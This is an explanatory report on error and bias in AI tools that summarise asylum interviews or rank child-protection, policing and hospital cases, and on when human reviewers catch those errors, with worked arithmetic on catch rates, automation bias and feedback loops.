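# Bias and error in AI tools that review sensitive records or rank tasks, and when human supervision catches them

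## What these tools do and what supervising them involves

Government agencies, hospitals and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) on *sensitive records*, which are files that can seriously harm the people they concern if misread or disclosed, such as asylum interviews, medical notes, benefit claims, criminal files and classified cables. The software is either a *review tool*, which reads records and summarises, flags, classifies or redacts them, or a *ranking tool*, which scores or orders cases and so determines which get human attention first, or at all. Both kinds make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a *reviewer*, a person who checks the output before or after it takes effect. The mistakes a reviewer can catch depend on what the reviewer can see, which differs considerably between the two kinds of tool.

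### A summary and a queue

In an invented asylum case, a woman spends a day answering an official's questions through an interpreter, and the transcript runs to 58 pages. She describes an arrest on page 12, then on page 41 corrects the year and adds that the police held her for three weeks. A review tool condenses the transcript into a page-and-a-half summary, which her caseworker reads first. The summary includes the arrest but gives the wrong year and leaves out the three weeks in custody.

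The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, has a tool that uses a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to condense transcripts. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) says that these transcripts can run to 50 pages or more and that the summaries are meant to help decision-makers get back into a case quickly. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that all asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026. The group points out that the tool writes new text instead of retrieving existing text, so it can drop or reframe a fact that matters to the claim.

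Still, anyone with the transcript can find the error in the invented case by checking page 41. The caseworker has the transcript but may not turn to that page. In the version that the Home Office piloted, summaries carried no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who doubted a line had to search the whole document. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, says that decision-makers must read all the evidence in a claim. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing critical of the tool, objects that caseworkers have no duty to verify its output against the source. These statements can both be true, because a duty to read the file does not include a duty to compare it with the summary. A caseworker who has already read a page and a half of summary may well read the other 58 pages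 looking for confirmation.

Reading an AI tool's output sometimes catches its errors. In *Fault Lines* (2026), which covers AI in British public services, a participant recalled a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found, when she read the summary, that it described something else entirely.

In an invented child-protection case, a teacher calls a hotline about a nine-year-old who arrives hungry and won't go home on Fridays. A ranking tool gives the referral 4 out of 20. The team that meets the next morning has dozens of referrals and only enough investigators for some of them, so it starts with the high scores and closes this one without a visit. The score is far too low because the family moved from another state last year, and the records that would have raised the score are still in that state. The team has no information that contradicts the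 score, and it skipped the visit that might have provided some because the score was low.

The best-known tool of this kind is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016. It estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the reason for having the tool was that hotline workers could see hundreds of data elements about a family but had little hope of using them systematically on each call. The county's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as supporting professional judgement, not replacing it.

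Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes how the first version worked, which ran until November 2018. The software weighed more than 100 factors for each child, produced scores from 1 to 20, and showed the screener and the supervisor the highest score on the referral. Staff could report a score that looked wrong but could not change it. The highest-risk referrals carried the label "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the county should investigate. A supervisor could still make an *override* (a reviewer's decision to depart from what the tool recommended), and the county documented and reviewed each one. Families got no score if the county held only basic information about them, such as age and address.

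A low place in the order can matter more than a small difference in score suggests. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, write down the rule behind a strict queue, an approach they find in emergency triage and schools as well as in child welfare. Sort people into ranked groups and serve the groups in order until the budget runs out. Everyone in a group that the budget fully covers has a chance of 1. In the group where it runs out, each person's chance is

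$$\frac{\text{places left}}{\text{people in the group}}$$

and below that group the chance is 0. Say a team can make 35 visits and has groups of 20, 30 and 50 referrals. The first 20 families all get a visit, the next 30 share 15 visits and so have an even chance, and the last 50 get nothing. A mistake that moves a child from the first group to the third takes her chance of a visit from certainty to zero. Real teams are looser than this, since a supervisor can send an investigator to a low-scoring family, but the supervisor needs some reason to do it.

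The family is unlikely to give that reason. *Better Together* (2025), which follows a child-protection team in one American county, notes that when the team turns away a referral, the family often never learns that anyone reported them.

Lawyers who use ranking software to sort large document collections can check the low-ranked documents with an elusion test. As ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* explains, the tester draws a random sample from the documents that nobody was going to produce or read, and counts how many were relevant. The equivalent in child protection would be to investigate a random sample of families whom the team had decided to leave alone, which is much harder to justify because an investigation is a burden on the family.

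### Error and bias

An *error* is a single wrong output, like the wrong year in the summary. When a tool sorts cases, an error can be a *false positive*, a case wrongly flagged, or a *false negative*, a case the tool should have flagged but did not. *Sibyl* (2021) describes the harm from each in child-welfare screening. A needless investigation can cause long-lasting distress and damage the parents' finances, careers and standing. A missed case prolongs a child's suffering and, at the extreme, ends in a death.

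Errors are easier to identify in a summary than in a score. A reviewer can check the year in a summary against the year the woman gave in the transcript. A score of 4 means that removal is unlikely but possible, so one harmed child among many with low scores does not prove the score wrong. To test the scoring, somebody has to follow many cases and compare outcomes with scores. Even then, a judge's removal order is only a stand-in, or *proxy label*, for the harm that people care about.

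*Bias*, as distinct from error, is a pattern across cases in which errors fall more heavily on one group or push that group's results in one direction. An average can hide it. Imagine 1,000 interview summaries. For 950 of them, the interpreter worked in a widely spoken language, and 19 of those summaries (2%) contain a serious mistake. The other 50 interviews were in a rare dialect, and 15 of those summaries (30%) contain one. The overall error rate is 3.4%, and a manager who sees only that figure could reasonably be satisfied with it.

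A tool can also be biased when its overall error rate is the same for every group. Suppose a ranking tool makes 10 mistakes per 100 referrals in each of two neighbourhoods. If 8 of the 10 are needless investigations in one neighbourhood, and 8 are children at risk whom the tool missed in the other, the tool does quite different harm in each.

Small trials are poorly suited to finding errors or bias that affect a particular group, because that group may contribute only a few cases. The Home Office acknowledged that its summary pilot was too small to test fully whether outcomes varied with applicants' characteristics.

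### Forms of supervision

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity by people in an assigned role to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. These people have to monitor the system and intervene when something is wrong. Under this definition, oversight succeeds if it makes harm less frequent or less severe, and signing a form doesn't count as success.

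In practice organisations arrange the work in a handful of ways, and often combine them.

| Form | Who checks | When | Errors it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking every output before use | A specialist or the caseworker | Before anyone relies on the output | Cases for which the tool produced no output; mistakes that only the source would reveal, if the checker lacks it |
| Approving each decision | The official who decides | Before the decision takes effect | Facts missing from what the official reads |
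| Handling flagged exceptions only | A reviewer with a queue of flags | When the tool or a rule raises a flag | Every mistake that raised no flag |
| Dip sampling | Quality-assurance staff | After the event | Errors outside the sample, especially rare ones and those in small groups |
| Periodic audit | An internal or outside auditor | At intervals of months or years | Individual mistakes, and whatever the logs left out |
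| Appeal | The person affected, then a tribunal or senior official | After an adverse decision | Errors that the person never learns of or cannot contest |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses common terms for these positions. A *human in the loop* approves each decision before it takes effect. A human *on the loop* watches and steps in on exceptions, and a human *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews performance in bulk.

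The Home Office pilot shows how the first two rows differ. Technical specialists read every summary and removed the faulty ones before any decision-maker saw them. After the decision-makers had decided the claims, assessors graded the quality of a *dip sample*, a small selection of the completed decisions. Those grades are weak evidence about the summaries, because a decision-maker who read the transcript properly could reach a sound decision despite a poor summary.

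Exception handling is attractive because it requires little human review, but it depends on the right outputs being flagged. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on how competent the reviewers are. Flags are often based on the tool's own estimate of its confidence, so they miss mistakes that the tool makes with high confidence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that even a system that detects high uncertainty will not necessarily hand the case to a person unless somebody has built a mechanism for doing so.

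Sampling and audits come too late to help the person whose case went wrong, but they can reveal patterns. This makes them well suited to finding bias, provided the sample has enough people from each group. The EDPS recommends drawing samples that represent different groups and checking more heavily where risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Audits can also examine the reviewers, for instance by measuring how often they simply agree with the tool.

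Appeal is the only form of supervision in which the checker knows the facts first-hand. The woman in the invented claim knows how long the police held her. But to correct the summary she has to know it exists, and Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office doesn't tell applicants about the AI summaries of their interviews or let them see or correct them. She could still appeal against a refusal, but she might not learn where the mistake came from. The nine-year-old is worse off because he has no decision to contest, and his best hope is that the teacher rings again.

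### Supervision in name only

Any form of supervision in the table can exist on paper but have no effect. In *nominal supervision*, a person signs off on the output but lacks the time, information or authority to disagree with it. The EDPS calls such oversight symbolic and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which people formally decide but in effect follow the system. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, where the overseer is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so.

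Time is the most obvious shortage, partly because organisations buy these tools to save staff time, and checking their output properly takes time. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that this conflict is worst with general-purpose AI. An officer reviewing a narrow tool's score adds context that the tool lacked, but an officer reviewing a language model's analysis can find a mistake only by already knowing the right analysis or working it out again. That seems right for open-ended analysis, but it is too strong for the asylum summary, where the officer can find the wrong year by searching the transcript, without reassessing the claim.

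A reviewer with plenty of time may still have nothing to check a score against. If a supervisor sees a score of 4 and no sign that the family's earlier records are in another state, they can't learn about those records by studying the score for longer.

Authority is harder to judge from outside, because the rules usually grant it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a decision-support tool for benefits caseworkers. The public register of algorithms presents the caseworker as having the final say. One participant pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers exercise that authority. They may be short of time, and they may have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to examine if they depart from the recommendation. Agreeing requires no justification. Asking for reasons is a sensible control on careless overrides,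 but if only disagreement needs one, accepting an error takes the caseworker less work than correcting it.

Lawmakers have their own definitions of human involvement, and an arrangement can satisfy one of them and remain nominal in this sense.

### Automation bias and how researchers look for it

The reviewer may still go along with the tool even if she has the afternoon free, the full transcript and a manager who welcomes disagreement. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) credits the concept to Mosier and Skitka, psychologists who studied how people work with automated aids.

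Relying too heavily on a tool produces two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes using the standard terms. In an error of *commission*, a person follows incorrect advice, as when a caseworker copies the wrong year from a summary into a refusal letter. In an error of *omission*, a person misses a problem the tool did not flag, as when a summary leaves out three weeks in custody and the caseworker never asks about them. Errors of omission are probably harder to resist, since a wrong statement at least gives the reader something to doubt. A low score can cause either error. One supervisor may take a score of 4 as advice to close a referral, while another may never open the referral because no warning appeared.

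People also override correct outputs when they trust a system too little or themselves too much, as *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that supervision is good, and a low one may only mean that the tool was usually right. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know the correct answer and, ideally, what the reviewer thought before seeing the output. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes one measure that counts how often people switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one.

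Few kinds of evidence supply all of that. Theory can show what must be true for a check to remove errors, given its assumptions. Tests of a tool on its own show which mistakes would reach a reviewer, but not what the reviewer would do with them. In experiments, researchers can plant known errors and count how many the participants catch, though the participants may be volunteers with nothing at stake. Field trials use working professionals and real cases, but the correct answer is often unknown or takes years to emerge. Monitoring data from live systems cover far more cases and can show how often staff depart from the tool's output, but usually not whether the staff or the tool was right. Investigations can reconstruct how a particular failure got past the people who should have stopped it, but they generally begin with a known disaster, so they show little about how often supervision works.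 Surveys can show what share of the responding organisations say they have a safeguard.

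## How errors arise and when a check removes them

Whether a reviewer can remove an error depends partly on where it came from. A score that is too low because of the data behind the tool is especially hard to correct, since staff decisions based on it can produce new records that match it.

### Errors in ranking tools

Developers build a ranking tool by collecting old cases, choosing an outcome recorded in each one, and fitting a model that predicts this outcome from what the file contained at the time. The outcome is usually a proxy label, which stands in for what the tool is meant to find. A child protection tool, for example, may predict removal orders in place of harm. A hospital tool for finding the sickest patients may predict future medical costs, which understate illness in people who get less treatment than they need. Collecting more cases doesn't fix this, because the new labels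 have the same flaw.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) points out such a gap in PredPol, software that forecasts crime to help police decide where to patrol. PredPol's data contain only incidents that residents reported or officers discovered, so it predicts where the police will record incidents, which may not be where most crime happens.

In hiring, the label a model learns to predict is often someone's earlier decision. Suppose a firm's managers seldom hired women as engineers. A model that learns to predict their choices accurately will score women lower. If the developers test it against other decisions by the same managers, it will appear to perform very well. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) makes this criticism of hiring tools at Amazon and elsewhere, and adds that the tools' own selections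 then become training data for later versions.

Some outcomes are missing from the records. If nobody visits a family, nobody learns whether the child was safe. A developer who counts these cases as "no harm" because none was recorded is building the tool on the assumption that the children were safe.

Staffing also produces errors, because it usually determines how far down a ranked list a team can go. If a team that can make 1,000 visits a year loses a third of its investigators, the family ranked 800th no longer gets a visit, though neither the family nor the tool has changed. The number of false negatives therefore depends on staffing as well as on the tool. If 400 cases are urgent and the team can make only 300 visits, even a perfect ranking leaves 100 urgent cases unvisited.

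### How investigations confirm the scores

In a hypothetical county, two neighbourhoods have 1,000 families each, and one family in ten has a serious problem in both. For historical reasons, investigators make 200 visits a year in the first neighbourhood and 50 in the second, choosing families at random within each. They find 20 problems in the first and 5 in the second. A tool that learns from these records scores the first neighbourhood four times as high. If the county then divides next year's 250 visits in proportion to the scores, investigators again make 200 and 50 visits and find the same numbers of problems. The results match the tool's forecast every year, and they would also match it if the other neighbourhood had received the 200 visits at the start.

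Ensign and colleagues prove a version of this with an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for a neighbourhood and the mix of colours stands for the police's current beliefs about crime. Each day someone draws a ball, sends an officer to that neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds an incident, another ball of the same colour goes in. When two neighbourhoods have identical crime rates, the long-run mix depends on chance and on the balls the urn started with, so it doesn't reliably show that the rates are equal.

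When crime rates differ slightly, at 10% and 11%, the urn ends up sending the officer to the second neighbourhood every time. That neighbourhood does have more crime, but patrols in proportion to crime would go there only about 52% of the time. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn on estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California, comparing the busiest area with the second busiest. Patrols in proportion to crime would have gone to the busiest area 56.7% of the time, but the urn moved towards sending them there 100% of the time.

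This happens because the urn counts incidents without accounting for how many visits it took to find them. If officers go to one area on 90% of days, nine-tenths of discoveries will come from there even when crime is equal. Ensign and colleagues propose giving each discovery less weight the more often officers visit the area. In their simulations, this brought the estimates back to about the true proportions. It can't work for a place that nobody visits, because there are no discoveries to weight.

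Calls from the public weaken the feedback loop, since residents report some crimes regardless of where police patrol. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the error shrank but did not disappear. Child protection is probably closer to this case than drug policing is, because teachers and doctors keep making referrals regardless of the scores. But a removal order seldom happens without an investigation, so a tool that predicts removals still depends on where investigators went. The proofs also assume that residents report crime at its true rate and that officers discover it at that rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues consider this assumption generous and warn that their remedy may fail if it does not hold.

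### Omission, invention and reframing

Language models go wrong in other ways. A model summarises an interview by generating text a fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the transcript, the instructions and the summary so far. Developers train models to stay close to the source, but the generation process doesn't itself include checking the finished sentences against the transcript.

A summary that reduces 58 pages to a page and a half must leave out nearly everything, so *omission* has to be judged by what the model drops. This depends partly on the instructions. A model asked to list the events that made a woman flee might leave out her three weeks in custody because she mentioned them while correcting a date. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns models that, when given a specific task, leave out safety-critical findings they would otherwise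 report. It predicts, from earlier research on automation bias, that clinicians will not recover those findings themselves.

*Invention* adds a detail, usually a plausible one, that the source does not contain, such as a statement that the police released the woman without charge. *Reframing* keeps the event but changes its meaning. For example, the woman said that officers told her to come with them, but the summary says she agreed to go with them.

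A careful caseworker who looks for each line of the summary in the transcript will catch the invention, because nothing in the transcript matches it. She may well miss the reframing, because she will find a passage that describes roughly the same event. She cannot catch the omission this way, since the summary has no line to look up. To find it, she has to read the transcript and check that each important fact is in the summary, which takes most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

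A reviewer cannot safely concentrate on the passages that look hard. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems as succeeding on some difficult tasks while failing on simpler ones.

### The arithmetic of a check

Three rates determine whether a check leaves fewer errors than it found. Let *e* be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong. Let *c* be the *catch rate*, the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the *wrong-override rate*, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes for the worse. The errors that survive are the wrong outputs she missed plus the correct ones she spoiled:

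$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

The check helps only if this is smaller than *e*, the error rate with no check at all. Subtracting and rearranging gives

$$f < \frac{ce}{1-e}$$

Consider a reviewer who catches half of all errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs, working through 1,000 files.

| | Tool wrong in 9% of files | Tool wrong in 1% of files |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before the check | 90 | 10 |
| Errors she corrects | 45 | 5 |
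| Correct files she spoils | about 18 | about 20 |
| Errors after the check | about 63 | about 25 |
| Highest *f* at which the check helps | about 4.9% | about 0.5% |

She is equally skilled in both columns. With the better tool, she has few errors to remove and 990 correct files where she could introduce new ones, so her check more than doubles the number of errors.

The formula counts every error as equally bad, so it doesn't settle whether the second check is worth having. She removes 5 errors and adds about 20, so the check is still worthwhile if each error she removes is more than about four times as harmful as each one she adds. This could easily be true if she catches wrongful refusals and the errors she adds are misspelt place names. Someone who approves everything unread has *c* and *f* both at zero and leaves the error rate unchanged.

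The overall error rate can also hide where a check is useful. In the earlier example of 1,000 interview summaries, 19 of the 950 from widely spoken languages were wrong, as were 15 of the 50 from a rare dialect. If the same reviewer checks all of them, errors rise to about 28 in the large group and fall to about 8 in the dialect group. Checking only the dialect interviews would cut total errors from 34 to about 27, but a manager who sees the total rise to about 36 when everything is checked might reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. These figures assume that the reviewer catches half the errors in both groups, which may be optimistic because any mistake the interpreter made during the interview is also in the transcript.

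Wrong overrides may also harm one group more than others. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites a study of sentencing in Virginia in which judges used their discretion over the same risk score in ways that varied by race.

An organisation that tracks only its error rate may overlook the volume of work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a review agency whose applications triple while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half, because three times as many cases at half the error rate produce 1.5 times as many errors.

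### Cases that nobody opens

The formula assumes that the reviewer looks at every output, but with a ranking tool she may look only at the top of the list. Suppose 10,000 referrals arrive, 400 of them are truly urgent, and the team can investigate 1,000. The tool puts 280 of the urgent referrals in the top 1,000, which is good, since a random choice of 1,000 would contain about 40. If the investigators make no mistakes, they find all 280 and correctly clear the other 720 families, but they still miss the 120 urgent cases further down the list. The catch rate for those 120 is zero however skilled the investigators are, because they never look at them.

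The team would not see the problem in its figures. More than a quarter of the families it visits are urgent, against 4% of all referrals, so the tool correctly appears to be working. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that results from selectively checked cases can mislead in either direction. In its example, scores run evenly from 0 to 1, and auditors check every case above 0.5 but almost none below. The true average outcome is 0.5, but the audited average is near 0.75 if high scores go with high outcomes and near 0.25 if they go with low ones.

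To find out about the other 9,000 referrals, somebody has to open some of them. A random sample of 300 would be expected to contain

$$300 \times \frac{120}{9{,}000} = 4$$

urgent cases, and the chance that it contains none is roughly $(1 - 120/9{,}000)^{300}$, or about 2%. A sample of 100 would miss them all about a quarter of the time. So 300 visits are very likely to show that the tool is missing urgent cases, but they give only a rough idea of how many. The sample could easily turn up anything from one to eight, which would suggest a total of anywhere between 30 and 240. Even a sample with no urgent cases would leave room for about 90 among the 9,000, at the usual 95% level of confidence.

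If the sample comes out of the same 1,000 visits, 300 other families lose theirs. Even if only one in ten of those families were urgent, the team would give up 30 urgent cases to find 4. In return, it gets an estimate of how many urgent cases it is missing, and training data that wasn't selected using the old scores. Each family in the sample had a 1 in 30 chance of a visit, so each urgent case found there represents 30, and the four together represent the missing 120. Ensign and colleagues use the same kind of weighting to stop the feedback loop.

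*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes checking only the flagged records as common practice. One of its audits, of job postings that an AI tool had labelled as remote or not, found about 22 misses for every false positive. The paper also recommends hiding any information that might sway the checker. In child protection, that would mean hiding the score from whoever judges the sampled referrals.

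Relying on flags also lowers the catch rate because the tool has to raise the flag and the reviewer then has to act on it correctly. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in the American food-assistance programme, assumes that each step succeeds 80% of the time. Together, the two steps fix only 64% of the errors the tool can detect, and none of the kinds it can't. When the simulation lowers the tool's detection rate to 60%, 17 jurisdictions reach their accuracy target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reach it if they keep some ordinary review of unflagged cases. These counts depend on the success rates, which the simulation assumes rather than measures.

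### Why reviewers may catch less as tools improve

So far we have assumed that the reviewer catches half of all errors, whatever the tool's error rate. Real reviewers probably don't, partly because people overlook rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment on this effect, in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most such misses to drifting attention.

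*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, so misses rise and false alarms usually fall. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets does not reliably worsen. In a review task, this would mean that *c* and *f* drop together. Suppose the tool is wrong in 10 of 1,000 files, and the reviewer, expecting few errors, now catches only 30% of them but spoils only 0.2% of the correct files. The reviewer fixes three errors and adds about two, so the check no longer increases the number of errors but only reduces it from ten to about nine.

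This evidence has limitations. The pattern of results suggests that small studies were more likely to be published if they found large effects. The effect was also larger when participants learned after each image whether they had been right, and caseworkers seldom get such feedback. Searching an X-ray of a suitcase also differs from comparing a summary with a transcript.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to review. Participants looked for a letter T among similar shapes while simulated software drew a box around its suggestion. They accepted more wrongly placed boxes when the software was right 95% of the time than when it was right 50% of the time, even though checking a box only meant looking at one letter. In a larger follow-up, this difference was too small to be statistically significant. Participants'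 overall accuracy still rose with the software's accuracy, so the more accurate software was worth having even if they checked it less well.

A reviewer may also check less because it makes sense to. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models someone who chooses how long to spend on each draft so as to minimise total time, including time that others later lose to escaped errors. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there and ten to repair it, while an escaped error costs ten hours. Checking then pays only if the tool's error rate is above

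$$\frac{5}{600-10} \approx 0.85\%$$

Above that level, the best policy is to check just long enough to bring escaping errors down to 0.85%, whatever the tool's error rate $e$. The reviewer then catches a fraction $1 - 0.0085/e$ of the errors. With a tool that is wrong 9% of the time, she spends about 12 minutes per draft and catches 91% of the errors. At 1%, she spends less than a minute and catches about 15%. Within this range, a better tool saves review time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through.

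In Lijo's model the reviewer counts everybody's losses, but in asylum or child protection the losses from a missed error fall mostly on the person in the file. If the reviewer counts only an hour of that loss, the same calculation gives an error-rate threshold for checking of 10%, so she doesn't check a tool that is wrong 9% of the time. Lijo also leaves out wrong overrides and assumes that the reviewer knows the tool's true error rate. In a test that used AI reviewers instead of people, a reviewer told that the drafting model made a tenth as many errors as it really did let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

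The oldest argument of this kind is in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses process plants and aircraft where a computer ran things and an operator was supposed to notice when it went wrong. Research on vigilance had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens. An automatic alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

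Bainbridge saw a further difficulty when an organisation installs a system because it does a job better than a person, then asks that person to check it. If the person's judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should prevail when the person and the system disagree. Bainbridge called the monitor's task "impossible". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes the same irony in AI used for medical diagnosis.

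The half-hour limit may not apply directly to a caseworker reading summaries of sensitive records, because each text is new and she sets her own pace. The "impossible task" applies more to checking a child-protection score than a summary, because a supervisor cannot redo the calculation and can only consider whether the result seems acceptable or whether she has information that the tool lacks.

Operators who stop doing a job by hand gradually lose the ability to do it. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, whom later generations couldn't replace. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents and concludes that overseeing them weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

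Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show how staff can lose the ability to catch errors even in an organisation that plans ahead. When an automated checker improves, each hour of staff practice prevents fewer errors, so the organisation provides less practice. In their numerical example, a better checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while it is working. When the checker first fails, the organisation with the better one detects 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for the organisation with the weaker one. These figures follow from inputs they chose. As evidence, they cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. A change in patients or effort could explain some of that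 drop.

### When a recommendation becomes the default

Reviewers sometimes accept a recommendation that they think is wrong, because it is safer for them. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who has a safe option and a risky one. In child protection, investigating is the safe option and closing the referral is the risky one. Say that a needless investigation does 1 unit of harm and a missed case does 9. A supervisor who wants to minimise harm should close a referral whenever the chance of danger is at most

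$$\frac{1}{1+9} = 10\%$$

Now the tool recommends an investigation. If she closes the referral anyway and the child comes to harm, there will be an inquiry, and the first question will be why she ignored the tool. Suppose she feels this as a further 10 units. She will then close the referral only if the chance of danger is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+9+10} = 5\%$$

She investigates every family between 5% and 10%, even though she estimates, after taking the recommendation into account, that these visits do more harm than good. Any information she had about those families that the tool lacked no longer affects whether she investigates them.

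In this model, the more people personally stand to lose by overriding the tool, the more often they follow it, and outcomes get worse or stay the same. In some settings, outcomes are worse than if the tool had made no recommendation. This can't happen when people have nothing personal to lose by overriding the tool, because extra information can't hurt a decision-maker who interprets the recommendation correctly.

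McLaughlin and Spiess base the personal penalty on audits, malpractice suits and the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. They expect less pressure on someone who departs from a recommendation in the cautious direction, such as a doctor who orders an unnecessary test. That may not hold where investigators can make only a few visits. If a supervisor sends an investigator to a family with a score of 4 and the investigator finds nothing, the supervisor has used a visit that a family with a score of 18 needed.

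In the model, the decision-maker suffers a personal penalty only when an override turns out badly, so someone who is certain of the right answer overrides freely. Avola's users may have to justify a decision in writing only when they disagree with the tool. That rule would deter some overrides that the penalty does not, because writing a justification takes time even when the override is right.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a tool should less often make the recommendation that people follow too readily, and should make none when its prediction is uncertain. Withholding a middling score discards information but leaves the supervisor free to use her own. This works only if she doesn't treat the missing score as a recommendation. We can't tell from the model how large the personal penalty for going against a recommendation is, so we can't tell whether withholding scores is worth the lost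 information.

### Measuring the catch rate and the wrong-override rate

To measure *c* and *f*, somebody has to independently establish the correct answer for a set of files, because a log of overrides doesn't show either one.

Estimating *f*, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong, takes many files when the tool is good. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer catches half its errors, the check helps only if *f* is below about 0.5%. To show that with 95% confidence, the organisation would need about 600 correct outputs in a row that the reviewer left alone, by the same calculation that Lijo uses for drafts without errors. The catch rate is even harder to estimate. A thousand files contain about ten errors, and a reviewer who catches half of all errors on average could easily catch three or seven of them.

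Planting errors gives the organisation more of them to count, but reviewers who meet errors often will expect them. The catch rate in a test where one file in ten is wrong may therefore be well above the rate in ordinary work, where one in a hundred is wrong. Bainbridge also objected to deliberately raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, but her reason was that they would stop trusting it.

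## Tests of the tools with no person involved

A tool's error rate, *e*, is easier to measure than a reviewer's catch rate or wrong-override rate, because a researcher can run the tool on thousands of records without asking anybody to check the results. Some researchers compare a tool's scores with what later happened to the people it scored. Others take a record, change only the name or gender, and run both versions through the tool. They don't need to know the correct answer, since any systematic difference between the outputs must come from the change. For tools that find items in text, such as names to redact, researchers compare the tool's results with experts' marks on the same documents. The main score is *recall*, the share of the marked items that the tool found.

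These tests leave out the reviewer. They also can't show how often an error reaches somebody's case, because that depends on how the organisation uses the output.

### Predicting cost in place of illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so many systems use a ranking tool to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial tool. They had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, which outside researchers seldom get. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

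The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. The hospital automatically put patients with the top 3% of scores forward for the programme. For the rest of the top 45%, it asked each patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same scores, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses do not fully explain the gap.

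As a forecast of cost, though, the tool treated the two groups about equally. Statisticians say that a score *R* shows no *calibration* bias for an outcome *Y* if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

This was roughly true when *Y* was cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so an auditor who checked the scores only against cost would have found almost nothing wrong. This was not true when *Y* was illness, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the reasons for the lower cost include difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination, and distrust of the health system.

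To estimate how many Black patients the tool was leaving out, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on illnesses recorded in the year the tool was meant to predict, so a real tool would probably fall short of that figure. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and those results are a better guide to what a real tool could achieve.

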